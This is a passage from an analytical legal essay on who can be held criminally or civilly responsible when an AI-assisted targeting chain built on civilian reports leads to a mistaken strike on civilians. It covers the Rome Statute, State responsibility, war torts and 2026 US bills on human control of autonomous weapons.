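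The army should also save the screen exactly as each reviewer saw it. A database can later show that the report times existed, but only a copy of the screen can show that the operator would have had to click to find them and that the officer could not have found them at all. The system should also log what each reviewer opened and for how long. At half a megabyte per image, copies of the screen for 4,000 targets a week would take up only about two gigabytes.

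Each strike also needs a named approver, who writes a sentence on why the target is lawful and what would have changed the decision. "Barracks confirmed" would not be enough. Writing "Soldiers seen at 17:10 yesterday, none seen today" might have stopped the attack, because the approver would probably have noticed that nobody had seen soldiers there that day. The name can stay in a sealed file if publishing it would make the officer a target. The unit also needs to record refusals in the same way, because if it keeps only approvals, it cannot show that anyone was able to refuse.

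Longo warns that audit trails can make strikes appear to be under human control without helping anyone exercise judgment. An approver who must write a sentence for every strike will soon start pasting the same one. The army should therefore give the records to someone outside the unit who can check for identical sentences, twelve-second reviews and unopened reports, and who can remove a reviewer before the next target comes up for approval.

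## Deciding who can be convicted for an unlawful strike

Even perfect records of the attack on the cultural centre would probably not lead to a war crimes conviction. They would show that the army broke IHL by failing to check the target properly, but the most obvious criminal charge, attacking civilians, requires that someone meant to attack them, and nobody in the chain did.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

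The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities (article 8(2)(b)(i)). The prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its target, and that the accused intended them to be. The attack doesn't have to hurt anyone. The ICC prosecutor's office notes in its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes* (2025) that the crime is complete when the attack is launched.

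Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for most of the Statute's crimes. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and ICC judges have read the second possibility as virtual certainty. The crime of attacking civilians may have a stricter requirement of direct intent, meaning that the attacker was aiming at civilians. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems), cites a 2008 ICC decision about two Congolese militia leaders for this view.

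An officer who bombs a real barracks, certain that the cook's children will also die, is not aiming at the children but may still be guilty under article 8(2)(b)(iv), which covers attacks launched in the knowledge that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The officer in the cultural centre case expected to kill soldiers and did not know the families were there, so this charge would also fail.

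An honest mistake about the facts therefore usually rules out a conviction. Heller (2023), a law professor who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, gives the example of a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance that he mistook for an enemy tank. The soldier has committed no war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. But judges may not believe a mistake was honest if, for example, someone says he mistook a clearly marked hospital for an ammunition dump in broad daylight.

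Some courts require a less culpable state of mind than the ICC does. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, though not negligently. Reckless people know there is a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Heller accepts that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary international law. Domestic law can require even less. An American soldier, for example, can face a court martial for involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, or for dereliction of duty, which doesn't require a death.

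Whether an officer who approved the attack at 09:50 could be convicted depends on the officer's state of mind and the court's standard. Any of these courts could convict an officer who knew about the families and wanted them dead. An officer who suspected that the soldiers may have left overnight, but signed because asking would take too long, has a good defence at the ICC and a much weaker one at a court that accepts recklessness. An officer who never considered whether they had left could be convicted only of an offence based on negligence, if the country has one that applies, although this officer may be the most careless of the three.

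### The people in the chain, one by one

The lack of intent protects others besides the officer and the crew. An accomplice must have assisted a crime, and a commander is liable only for crimes that subordinates committed. If the people who ordered and carried out the attack made an honest mistake, most charges against others involved also fail. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) makes the same point about the commanders and programmers of autonomous weapons, who cannot be convicted for causally contributing to an attack unless they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

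| Person | Most plausible charge | What probably fails | Evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter | Aiding the attack | Intent. She truthfully reported soldiers | A second report of soldiers, sent after she had seen the families move in |
| Four other reporters | Aiding the attack, or a domestic offence of false reporting | Intent. They believed the soldiers were there | A message showing that one of them knew the hall was full of civilians |
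| Engineers | Aiding the attack | There is no crime to aid, and they had no wish to help with one | Proof that they built the system to pass off civilian sites as military |
| Operator | Aiding the attack | Knowledge that the site was civilian | A log showing that the operator had seen civilians in the photograph and forwarded the site anyway |
| Approving officer | Ordering the attack | Intent to attack civilians | A record that someone had told the officer about the families |
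| Drone crew | Perpetration | Intent to attack civilians | Audio in which they recognise the people inside before firing |
| Commander | Command responsibility | There is no crime by subordinates | Earlier deliberate attacks on civilians that the commander knew about and ignored |

The case against the crew would depend mostly on the recordings from the several minutes they spent watching. If a child had come out of the door and one of them had mentioned it, they could no longer say they knew of no civilians. They could still say they took the hall for a barracks with a child in it, and the question would then be whether they knew the harm would be excessive. They could also rely to some extent on their orders, since an order to hit a "barracks" isn't manifestly unlawful. The Rome Statute allows that defence to soldiers who were legally obliged to obey an order and did not know it was unlawful,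 unless it was manifestly so.

The operator's twelve-second glance helps the defence against a war crimes charge, because an operator who never opened the reports didn't know how old they were. A colleague who opened them, felt uneasy and forwarded the site anyway would be in more legal danger, despite having done more of the job. Some national courts treat people as if they knew a fact when they avoided checking it because they strongly suspected it was true. That rule would not cover an operator who skipped the reports out of habit. Only a charge based on negligence would, and it would raise the question of whether anyone had trained the operator to open them.

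The four neighbours who copied the woman's post lied about having seen the soldiers, but they believed the soldiers were there, and helping one's army attack soldiers is not a war crime. A prosecutor could look for a domestic offence of making false reports, but the penalty would probably be small.

Heller thinks that a long chain of people can make a conviction easier, because one of them may have known what the others didn't. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know that it couldn't tell the difference, but the programmer did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

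It is hard to see whose crime the programmer aided, because the officer is innocent on Heller's own account and a weapon cannot commit a crime. The Rome Statute allows a court to convict someone of committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one, and a prosecutor would do better to try that. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the programmer meant the police to die, and knowing that software confuses two uniforms falls far short of that. At the ICC, aiding also requires that the accomplice act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The engineers in the cultural centre case are even further from guilt than Heller's programmer. They knew about the three-report rule and the classifier's test results, but they wanted the system to find soldiers.

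### A liar, and a commander who knew

In a variation of this case, a man in the village wants his neighbour's land. There have never been any soldiers in the neighbour's house, but the man reports a barracks there from his own phone and two borrowed ones. After the fusion system forwards the site, the operator and the officer pass it on, and a missile kills the neighbour.

The liar has the intent that the soldiers, who made an honest mistake, lack. The simplest charge against him is murder under domestic law. A war crimes prosecutor could argue that he attacked a civilian through the army, since deceiving someone into carrying out a crime is a standard way of committing it through another person. His lawyer would reply that he didn't control the attack, because three other people could have stopped it. This defence is reasonable if they really checked. But if the operator forwarded every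 site with three accounts behind it and the officer approved whatever the operator forwarded, the liar effectively chose the target himself by using three phones.

His private motive would not protect him from conviction. A war crime needs a link to the armed conflict, but according to the ICC prosecutor's draft policy, the perpetrator doesn't have to intend to further the conflict. It is enough that the conflict played a substantial part in, for example, his ability to commit the crime, and without the conflict he could hardly have had a missile fired at his neighbour. German courts dealt with similar cases after 1945. In 1949 a court in Bamberg convicted a woman who had got rid of her husband by reporting his remarks about Hitler, although it did not treat the judges who had sentenced him as criminals.

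In the second variation, the reporters are honest, but the commander receives a memo, initials it and changes nothing. According to the memo, 18 per cent of the sites attacked through the chain contain no soldiers, and operators missed 60 of 100 false sites that testers had planted in the queue.

Any one strike is still much more likely to hit soldiers than not. But if the errors are independent, the chance that 100 strikes all hit genuine sites is 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about one in 400 million. The commander therefore knows that some strikes will hit places with no soldiers, and in inhabited villages some of those places will contain civilians. This looks like awareness of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. The commander would still have a good defence at the ICC, because civilians have to be the intended object of the attack and he would prefer every missile to hit soldiers. In its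 2019 judgment on the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the Court accepted that the crime can include indiscriminate attacks by someone who knows civilians are present. But the judges had in mind fighters who target an area without picking out anything military in it, whereas each strike in this chain has a specific target, however badly chosen.

Command responsibility requires less knowledge, but it applies only if subordinates commit crimes. Article 28 covers a military commander who "should have known" that subordinates were committing crimes or about to, and a civilian superior who consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated this. The commander's subordinates acted honestly and committed no crimes, so the commander cannot be convicted on this basis even with the memo in evidence.

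A court that accepts recklessness could convict the commander directly for ordering or authorising the attacks. He knew the figures for the risk, had time to think, and could have reduced the risk with little effort by making operators open the reports. Everyone else in the chain can say they didn't know how often the process went wrong. On these facts, a prosecutor should look at the commander first, and the initialled memo is the most important document in the case.

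Command responsibility would become useful again if someone below the commander had acted criminally, for example an operator who knowingly forwarded schools full of children as targets to raise the unit's score. Investigators might be unable to identify the operator, but they wouldn't have to. Heller points to the 2006 trial judgment in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, which held that a prosecutor need not name the culprits if they clearly belonged to a group under the superior's control. Heller would extend this rule to a defence contractor's executives if the culprit must have been one of the company's programmers.

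### The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

On 3 December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published its final policy on crimes committed or assisted by digital means. The policy seems to cover both phone reports and targeting software. According to the American Society of International Law, the office's position is that all Rome Statute crimes can be committed wholly or partly by cyber means. The office says it is ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators", according to GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*.

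The International Criminal Court prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes doesn't make it easier to convict people for honest mistakes. It does not expand the Court's jurisdiction, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*, and a prosecutor's policy does not bind the judges. According to the draft, the prosecution must prove the mental element in every case. Pircher (2025), in *The OTP’s Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, notes that the draft covered software used to assign and authorise unlawful attacks, which is close to what a fusion system does. But cases involving AI were to follow the same principles as any others, according to Urs (2025), in *Introduction to the Symposium*.

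Criminal responsibility is a greater concern for people who help knowingly. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warns that employees of firms supplying armed forces with cloud storage or AI tools may be criminally responsible if they purposefully facilitate a crime. The ICC can try the employees but not the firm. An engineer who keeps tuning a classifier after learning that the army uses it to find and kill civilians has reason to take this warning seriously, while one whose classifier merely makes mistakes has little to fear from it.

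The policy also recommends common-purpose liability, which holds accomplices guilty for contributing to a group's crime. Rethinking SLIC, a law blog, objects that the policy offers no specific hypotheticals to show why this would work especially well, beyond a reference to military units assisted by cyber operators. Common-purpose liability also requires an intentional contribution to the crimes themselves. Sending an army information about soldiers doesn't meet that requirement, even if the same army commits crimes elsewhere.

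The International Criminal Court may also be unable to try Ukrainians for war crimes in such strikes. When Ukraine joined the Court in January 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals. Lawyers disagree about the declaration's effect, because Ukraine had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in broader terms before joining.

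### Kunduz and Kabul

No court has yet decided a case like that of the cultural centre. The closest American precedents are two mistaken strikes in Afghanistan in which several people each held part of the information. Neither led to a criminal charge.

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had taken off early without a full briefing, and its systems did not contain the list of protected sites. It then moved away from its planned position after a missile threat, and the coordinates that Afghan forces had supplied appeared to point to an empty field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. Shortly before firing, they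 sent its coordinates to their headquarters, which did have the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched a protected site.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, through measures such as suspension, removal from command and letters of reprimand. The head of US Central Command, General Joseph Votel, said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional, although the investigation had found that some personnel failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. That reasoning would succeed at the ICC, but an unintentional strike can still be reckless, and American military law also punishes culpable negligence. No court considered whether the strike was reckless or negligent, and Médecins Sans Frontières never got the independent investigation it asked for.

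The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. American forces had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours, believing it belonged to a bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch. They seem to have mistaken the water containers he loaded into it for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the strike, though the inspector general said this was easy to miss in real time. That December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

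The Kabul strike shows the risk of relying too much on longer observation. The analysts had far more time than the drone crew in the cultural centre case, but they spent it fitting what they saw to what they already believed.

A German case more closely resembles a chain that begins with reports. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. An Afghan informant had repeatedly said by phone that only insurgents were with them, but villagers had come to collect fuel, and many died. German federal prosecutors closed the case the following year because Klein had believed that no civilians were there. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately. Klein asked one source the same question several times, which gives less protection against error than asking several sources once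 each.

### Whether AI makes the gap wider

These cases support the central claim in Heller's article, which answers critics who want to ban autonomous weapons because nobody could be held criminally responsible for their mistakes. Heller replies that human soldiers already make such mistakes and go unpunished. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In his view, this gap in responsibility is an argument against AI only if machines make unpunishable errors more often than people do.

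Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, accepts that the gap is old but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks people use the word "mistake" too readily for failures built into how an organisation works. She also rejects the comparison between human errors and machine errors, because in a modern targeting process they are linked. A person may make the final error only because something earlier in the system made it almost unavoidable. She quotes Hathaway and Khan's observation that, after a strike kills civilians, everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible. She argues that AI makes this worse by adding layers of decisions.

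Bo also worries about the opposite injustice, in which a court blames whoever was nearest to the strike. In some aviation accidents, investigators found that blame stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The operator at the cultural centre would be an obvious person to blame in the same way.

In a second article, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies to Bo on how people and machines work together. He concedes that her worry about automation bias is reasonable, but says the bias matters only if the machine's advice is wrong. He doesn't address her argument about accountability.

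Heller is right that criminal law would struggle with the cultural centre even without AI. If five neighbours had telephoned a sergeant who kept a tally on paper, the officer would have made the same honest mistake with the same legal result. But this doesn't show that AI leaves the gap the same size. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on the wrong target, and prosecutors can convict someone for one mistake in ten. That leaves 90 wrong strikes with nobody to convict. Now suppose software halves the error rate, but the army carries out 3,000 strikes, and the longer chain means that prosecutors can convict someone for only one mistake in twenty. Of 150 wrong strikes, about 142 then leave nobody to convict. On these invented figures, AI passes Heller's test because unpunishable errors fall from 9 per cent of strikes to under 5, even though their number rises by more than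 half.

Bo explains how AI could widen the gap but has no figures showing that it has. When she wrote, no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting. The cultural centre case does support her on one point. Heller hopes that someone in a long chain will have known enough, but here the reasons for doubt were scattered among the engineers, the unopened reports and the crew's video, and criminal law does not add different people's knowledge together.

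Bo expects criminal law to rely more on whether people foresaw a risk, and on failures to supervise. Courts could then convict the commander with the memo and the officer who suspected that the soldiers had gone. Convicting an operator who had a few hours' training and a screen that hid the dates would be harder to justify, unless the army had clearly told the operator to check them. The officer who never wondered whether the soldiers had gone would still escape conviction under a test based on what the accused actually foresaw.

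### What has happened to informants

Courts have convicted civilians whose messages led to strikes, but the best-documented convictions are for treason. On 27 June 2023 a man in Kramatorsk, in eastern Ukraine, sent a contact in the Russian-backed forces two Telegram video messages showing a café where Ukrainian soldiers were present. A Russian missile hit the café the same day, killing 13 people. Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld his life sentence for treason in March 2026, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Life imprisonment for treason* (2026).

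*Out of Control*, an investigation by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds with Project Expedite Justice, examines the same strike from the attackers' side. It describes off-duty, unarmed soldiers attending a birthday party in the basement of a busy restaurant, and says that only two of the dead were active servicemen. The missile hit more than two hours after the informant's last known observation. It took an estimated 9 to 15 minutes to arrive, and nobody could call it back after launch.

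Truth Hounds concludes that the strike was a war crime under article 8(2)(b)(iv), and infers the attackers' knowledge largely from their decision to use a warhead of about 500 kilograms in a crowded area. The inference is reasonable because, unlike the officer in the cultural centre case, the attackers almost certainly knew that civilians would be there, since the target was a restaurant. A court would still want to know what the person who chose the missile had been told, and the informant's videos might help show this.

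The treason conviction doesn't depend on any of this, because the prosecution had to show that the man helped the enemy. He could have received the same sentence if the missile had killed only soldiers in a lawful attack. Other Ukrainian courts have taken the same approach. UNN reports that two men received life sentences in December 2025 for passing on the coordinates of military sites. Kyiv Independent's *Man who aided Russian strikes on central Kharkiv sentenced to life* describes the same penalty for an informant who had also reported civilian infrastructure. These sentences offer little guidance about the woman at the cultural centre, who was helping her own country's army.

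The worst of these strikes hit the village of Hroza, in Kharkiv region, on 5 October 2023. A Russian missile struck a café during a memorial meal for a Ukrainian serviceman and killed 59 people. UN human rights monitors found no sign of a military target there. The Security Service of Ukraine identified two local brothers as the informants. The service and prosecutors published messages that they said implicated the brothers. According to the Kyiv Independent, prosecutors later charged one of them in absentia, again with treason. No verdict appears to have been reported. RBC-Ukraine says that the brothers had already moved to Russia.

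Ukraine also accused a Russian officer, Konstantin Nagaiko, of direct involvement in the strike, but he was killed and can no longer stand trial. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports that a Russian court has convicted two women, in their absence, of killing him.

A war crimes case against the brothers would depend on what they knew about the people at the meal. If their messages show they knew the mourners were civilians and wanted them killed, they could be guilty of aiding an attack on civilians. If they had also deceived the Russian crew about who was there, they could instead be guilty of committing the attack through the crew. If they believed the café would be full of soldiers, they may have betrayed their country without committing a war crime.

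## Deciding what the State must answer for

The State whose crew hit the cultural centre very probably has to answer for the eleven deaths, even if no court can convict anyone. Similarly, a company may have to pay for a wall that its driver damages at work, although the driver meant no harm and committed no crime.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Lawyers widely regard the Articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A State commits an internationally wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, adds that establishing a wrongful act does not require proof of causation, and that the state of mind of the people involved is in principle irrelevant.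 Causation matters later, for reparation, which a State owes only for injury that its wrongful act caused.

### Whose conduct counts as the State's

Article 4 attributes the conduct of a State's organs to the State, and an army is an organ. The approving officer and the drone crew therefore acted for the State, and would have done so even if they had disobeyed orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a war responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do.

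A strike by soldiers is therefore attributable to the State however the information arose. A government cannot disown the attack by showing that a villager lied, a volunteer was careless or a company's program misidentified a lorry as a troop carrier. Pacholska reaches the same result for a weapon that fires without any human confirmation, because a commander decided to use it. She suggests that the law could one day treat such weapons as agents of the State, mainly so that a State could be responsible without blaming a commander who tested and used the weapon properly. The strike on the cultural centre can be attributed to the State without that change, because people approved the target and fired.

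The status of people earlier in the chain matters if their own conduct broke the law. If the operator was a civilian volunteer, as Griselda's founders were, the State's lawyers might argue that the State is not responsible for the volunteer's carelessness. That argument would fail under Article 5 if national law had given the volunteer's organisation some public authority, such as the power to nominate targets. It would also fail under Article 8 if the volunteer was acting on the State's instructions or under its direction or control, which is likely if an officer sets the shifts and the rules for forwarding sites. Even if neither article applied, the army's decision to rely on an unsupervised outsider would still be the State's own conduct.

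The same tests apply to contractors. The Commission's commentary gives private prison guards as an example under article 5, because they exercise a public power to detain people. Article 8 probably covers a contractor's analyst who selects targets under an officer's direction. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) includes private military contractors among those for whom a State can be responsible on this basis. An engineer who fixes bugs at the company's head office is much less likely to be covered by either article.

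Most civilians who send reports act for themselves. Article 8 requires instructions, direction or control by the State, and an appeal to anyone who sees enemy soldiers is probably too general to qualify. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Ayatollah Khomeini's public declarations did not amount to an instruction to seize the American embassy in Tehran. If an officer had written back to the woman and told her to walk past the hall and count the trucks, her walk would probably have been attributable to the State. The man who reports his neighbour's house as a barracks because he wants the land is not acting for the State, but the State still has to answer for firing at the house without checking.

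### Whether a mistake breaks the rule

Breach is harder to establish than attribution. In Pacholska's main example, an armed group attacks a village one evening and the villagers flee across the fields towards a foreign army's base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The base's defence system identifies them as a threat. The villagers ignore lights and audio warnings, the sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Suppose nobody could feasibly have done more to find out who they were. The army has attacked civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether it has violated the principle of distinction.

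Some scholars think that an honest mistake may excuse a commander who attacks civilians but does not excuse the State. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", but the basic rule against making civilians the object of attack does not contain that word, so they infer that the basic rule is objective.

Others reply that directing an attack at civilians requires some intention to do so. Pacholska finds more support for this view, though not much. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it found no evidence of an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". In 2017 the High Court in London, in a case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also read intention into the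 rule. Pacholska concludes that it is defensible to say an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the rule.

That is probably the better reading of the law as it stands, but the precedents are weak. The claims commission was considering damage from shelling, not a strike on a misidentified target, and it looked for indiscriminate attacks as well as intentional ones. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision. Some scholars add that States seem to regard reasonable mistakes as lawful, because they usually pay the victims without admitting responsibility. Pacholska rejects this argument because States pay in the same way after obvious violations.

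The disagreement does not affect careless mistakes. If an army attacks civilians because it failed to take feasible precautions, lawyers commonly treat the attack as a breach of the rules on both precautions and distinction. The strike on the cultural centre is one such case. The result would be less certain if five people had seen soldiers there that morning, the crew had watched for half an hour, and the soldiers had then left through a cellar nobody knew about. The State would then owe the families reparation on the objective view, but nothing on Pacholska's view.

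The obligation to verify binds the State, and the army had the times of the reports in its database. A government might still argue that even the actual strike was a reasonable mistake, since the officer read "five civilian sources" and "vehicles confirmed by imagery" on the screen. But if only the officer's screen counted, an army could make its mistakes reasonable by showing its officers less. The same reasoning applies to the strike on the school at Minab, where an analyst had recorded the changes to the site in a system that the planners did not use. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike. If that is true, the mistake looks even less reasonable.

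Another possible defence is that the software failed. Lawyers have traditionally not regarded harm from a technical error, such as a missile whose fin breaks in flight, as a breach of IHL. Pacholska doubts that they should extend this view to every malfunction of military AI, and asks whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a technical error or a mistake of fact. In the case of the two lorries, it was a mistake of fact, because nothing in the classifier broke. It labelled lorries as it had been trained to, and the army could have measured its error rate. A serious design fault could also raise a separate question under article 36 of the Protocol, which requires States to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare.

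Repeated mistakes weaken each of these defences. Hathaway, a Yale law professor, and Khan, an investigative journalist, studied more than 1,300 American military assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged just over 200 of the allegations credible. Hathaway and Khan argue that many errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from earlier ones. In their view, a State may have a duty to prevent violations even where no individual can be held responsible. The commander who initialled the memo about empty sites may therefore have committed no war crime, while the State was in breach every time it used the unrepaired chain to attack another unverified building.

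### Allies and companies that supply the chain

Under article 16, a State that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helping State committed it. Suppose an ally supplied the satellite images and the classifier for the strike on the cultural centre. If the ally knew nothing about the three-report rule or the one-line summaries, it would probably not be responsible. If it had read the memo showing that 18 per cent of the attacked sites contained no soldiers, and kept sending images, the case against it would be much stronger.

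Even then, an ally that wants every missile to hit soldiers could argue that it didn't intend the mistakes. The Commission's commentary says that the help must be given with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, and some lawyers take this to mean that the helper must intend it. This reading would excuse almost any supplier of a careless army, so there is good reason to prefer the text of the article, which mentions only knowledge.

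The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions avoids the problem because it requires States to act on what they know. Hathaway and Khan say that a State aware of violations by a partner must take steps to end them, and should withdraw its support if they continue. Pacholska describes the duty as firmly established in customary law where it concerns a State's own forces. Whether it also covers other States' forces is more controversial, and the United States does not accept that it does. One practical way for an ally to comply is to refuse to connect its images to a targeting system that hides the age of the reports. If the ally's own staff help plan an attack, the duty to verify also applies to them directly.

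The 2001 Articles concern only States, not companies, so families who want to sue a software supplier generally have to use national law. In American law, they face several obstacles. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from some claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had disclosed the dangers it knew about. In 2009 an appeals court in Washington dismissed claims by Iraqi detainees against contractors who had worked within the military's operations, partly because it did not want ordinary injury law to regulate the battlefield. The company can also argue that an officer's decision came between its software and the explosion.

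Such suits can succeed. In 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered the contractor CACI to pay 42 million dollars to three former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison, but the case had taken 16 years and concerned deliberate abuse. A family would find it harder to show that a supplier is liable for a classifier that misidentified a lorry, especially if the classifier's error rates are secret. The family would have the strongest case against a company that concealed those rates from the army, because the company could not then argue that the army had accepted the risk.

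### Why States seldom pay

A State responsible for a violation owes full reparation, as an international court stated in 1928 in a dispute over a factory at Chorzów. Hathaway and Khan explain that this means restitution where possible, compensation, and satisfaction, which includes acknowledging the wrong and expressing regret. The State must also stop any continuing violation. For the strike on the cultural centre, it should pay the families, admit what happened, and repair the chain from civilian report to strike before using it again.

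The families have few ways to make it do so. Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* points out that neither State responsibility nor international criminal law gives individual victims a right to compensation. Another State normally has to bring the claim, usually the victims' own. But the people in the hall were citizens of the State that fired, since its army was attacking a village in its own territory that the invader had occupied. The strike was still a breach, because the Protocol's rules on attacks expressly apply in such territory. Other parties to the Geneva Conventions could complain on the victims' behalf, though few governments would do this to a friendly country under invasion. The families are left with the country's own courts, or a human rights court if the country has accepted its jurisdiction.

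Foreign victims also face State immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had wrongly allowed its courts to hear claims against Germany over atrocities in the Second World War, because a State is immune in foreign courts for what its armed forces do in a war. States are often protected in their own courts too. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) describes States' immunity from injury claims over war as nearly blanket, and argues that policy, not legal theory, explains it. Relatives of people killed in Colonel Klein's air strike near Kunduz sued Germany in German courts and lost. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court held that the ordinary law of State liability did not cover German combat operations abroad.

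A family has to know who fired and why before it can show that the army was careless, and secrecy prevents many families from finding out. Khan obtained the American assessments only by suing the Pentagon, and received them in batches over three years. If a strike began with civilian reports, the best evidence would be the times of those reports and the classifier's scores, and the defendant would hold all of it.

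Governments sometimes make voluntary payments, which can reach people faster than compensation from a lawsuit. Germany accepted no liability for Klein's strike but gave 5,000 dollars to families of those killed. When a government pays this way, it chooses whom to pay and how much, and it doesn't have to say whether it broke the law. The money can help a family with funeral costs, but it gives the army little reason to find out whether its reports came from five witnesses or one.

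### War torts

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and it need not be a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes an international system that would make States pay for harm to civilians in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. It would operate alongside war crimes law, just as injury claims operate alongside prosecutions within a country. The families in the hall would not have to prove that the operator was careless, and the families in the version with the hidden cellar would also receive some compensation.

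Crootof argues that this would compensate more victims and give States a reason to harm fewer people. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 100 hit the wrong place. Watching every target for another half hour would cost 2,000 dollars a strike, or 2 million in total, and would prevent 40 of the mistakes. If the army had to pay 100,000 dollars for each mistake, the extra watching would save it 4 million in compensation. If it had to pay only when victims proved carelessness, and only one in ten could, the saving would fall to 400,000, less than the cost of the watching. Armies are not run for profit, but a finance ministry would still take notice of the difference.

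The incentive might not affect the people who decide to fire. If the treasury pays, the drone unit loses nothing, and a rich State may come to regard compensation as the price of firing quickly. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, thinks a rule close to strict liability is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. The rule could do this by increasing the attacker's bill when a defender hides soldiers among civilians. An exception for such cases would help, but the two sides would then argue about whether the defender had done so. Liability without fault also would not establish which army fired the missile, so secrecy would remain a problem.

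Much would depend on what level of harm counts, how a claimant must prove causation, and which defences and remedies are allowed. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) examines these questions. Crootof prefers a permanent institution to commissions that States create for one conflict, because such commissions help only particular groups of victims. The claims commission for Ukraine, for example, is meant for damage that Russia caused, so it would not help someone whose house a Ukrainian missile had hit by mistake.

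*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes that States pay any civilian whom their military operations harm, through a scheme modelled on one the United States has used for its civilian contractors since the Second World War. A country could do this without waiting for a treaty, so it is probably more achievable than war torts. War torts would do more for families who want an independent body to rule on their claim. Neither should replace a finding of breach where an army was careless, because the families of the cultural centre are owed an admission as well as money.

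### What the US Congress considered in 2026

American lawmakers concentrated on preventing such strikes. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft would require ways to intervene in or shut down a system, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a new repository of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible.

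On 5 June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee's text would effectively override that order if it became law.

The committee drew on several bills, which Just Security compares. In July, three House members introduced another, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would put human oversight requirements, now set only by the Pentagon's own policy, into federal law.

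| Measure | Main provision relevant to targeting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Human judgment, records of target selection, reports of failures | Committee approved it in June |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing, and operators' ability to switch systems off | Introduced 8 June; the committee's text largely follows it |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Training and design that help commanders understand a weapon | Introduced; the committee used substantial parts |
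| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A clear chain of command, and tests with civilians realistically present | Introduced in June |
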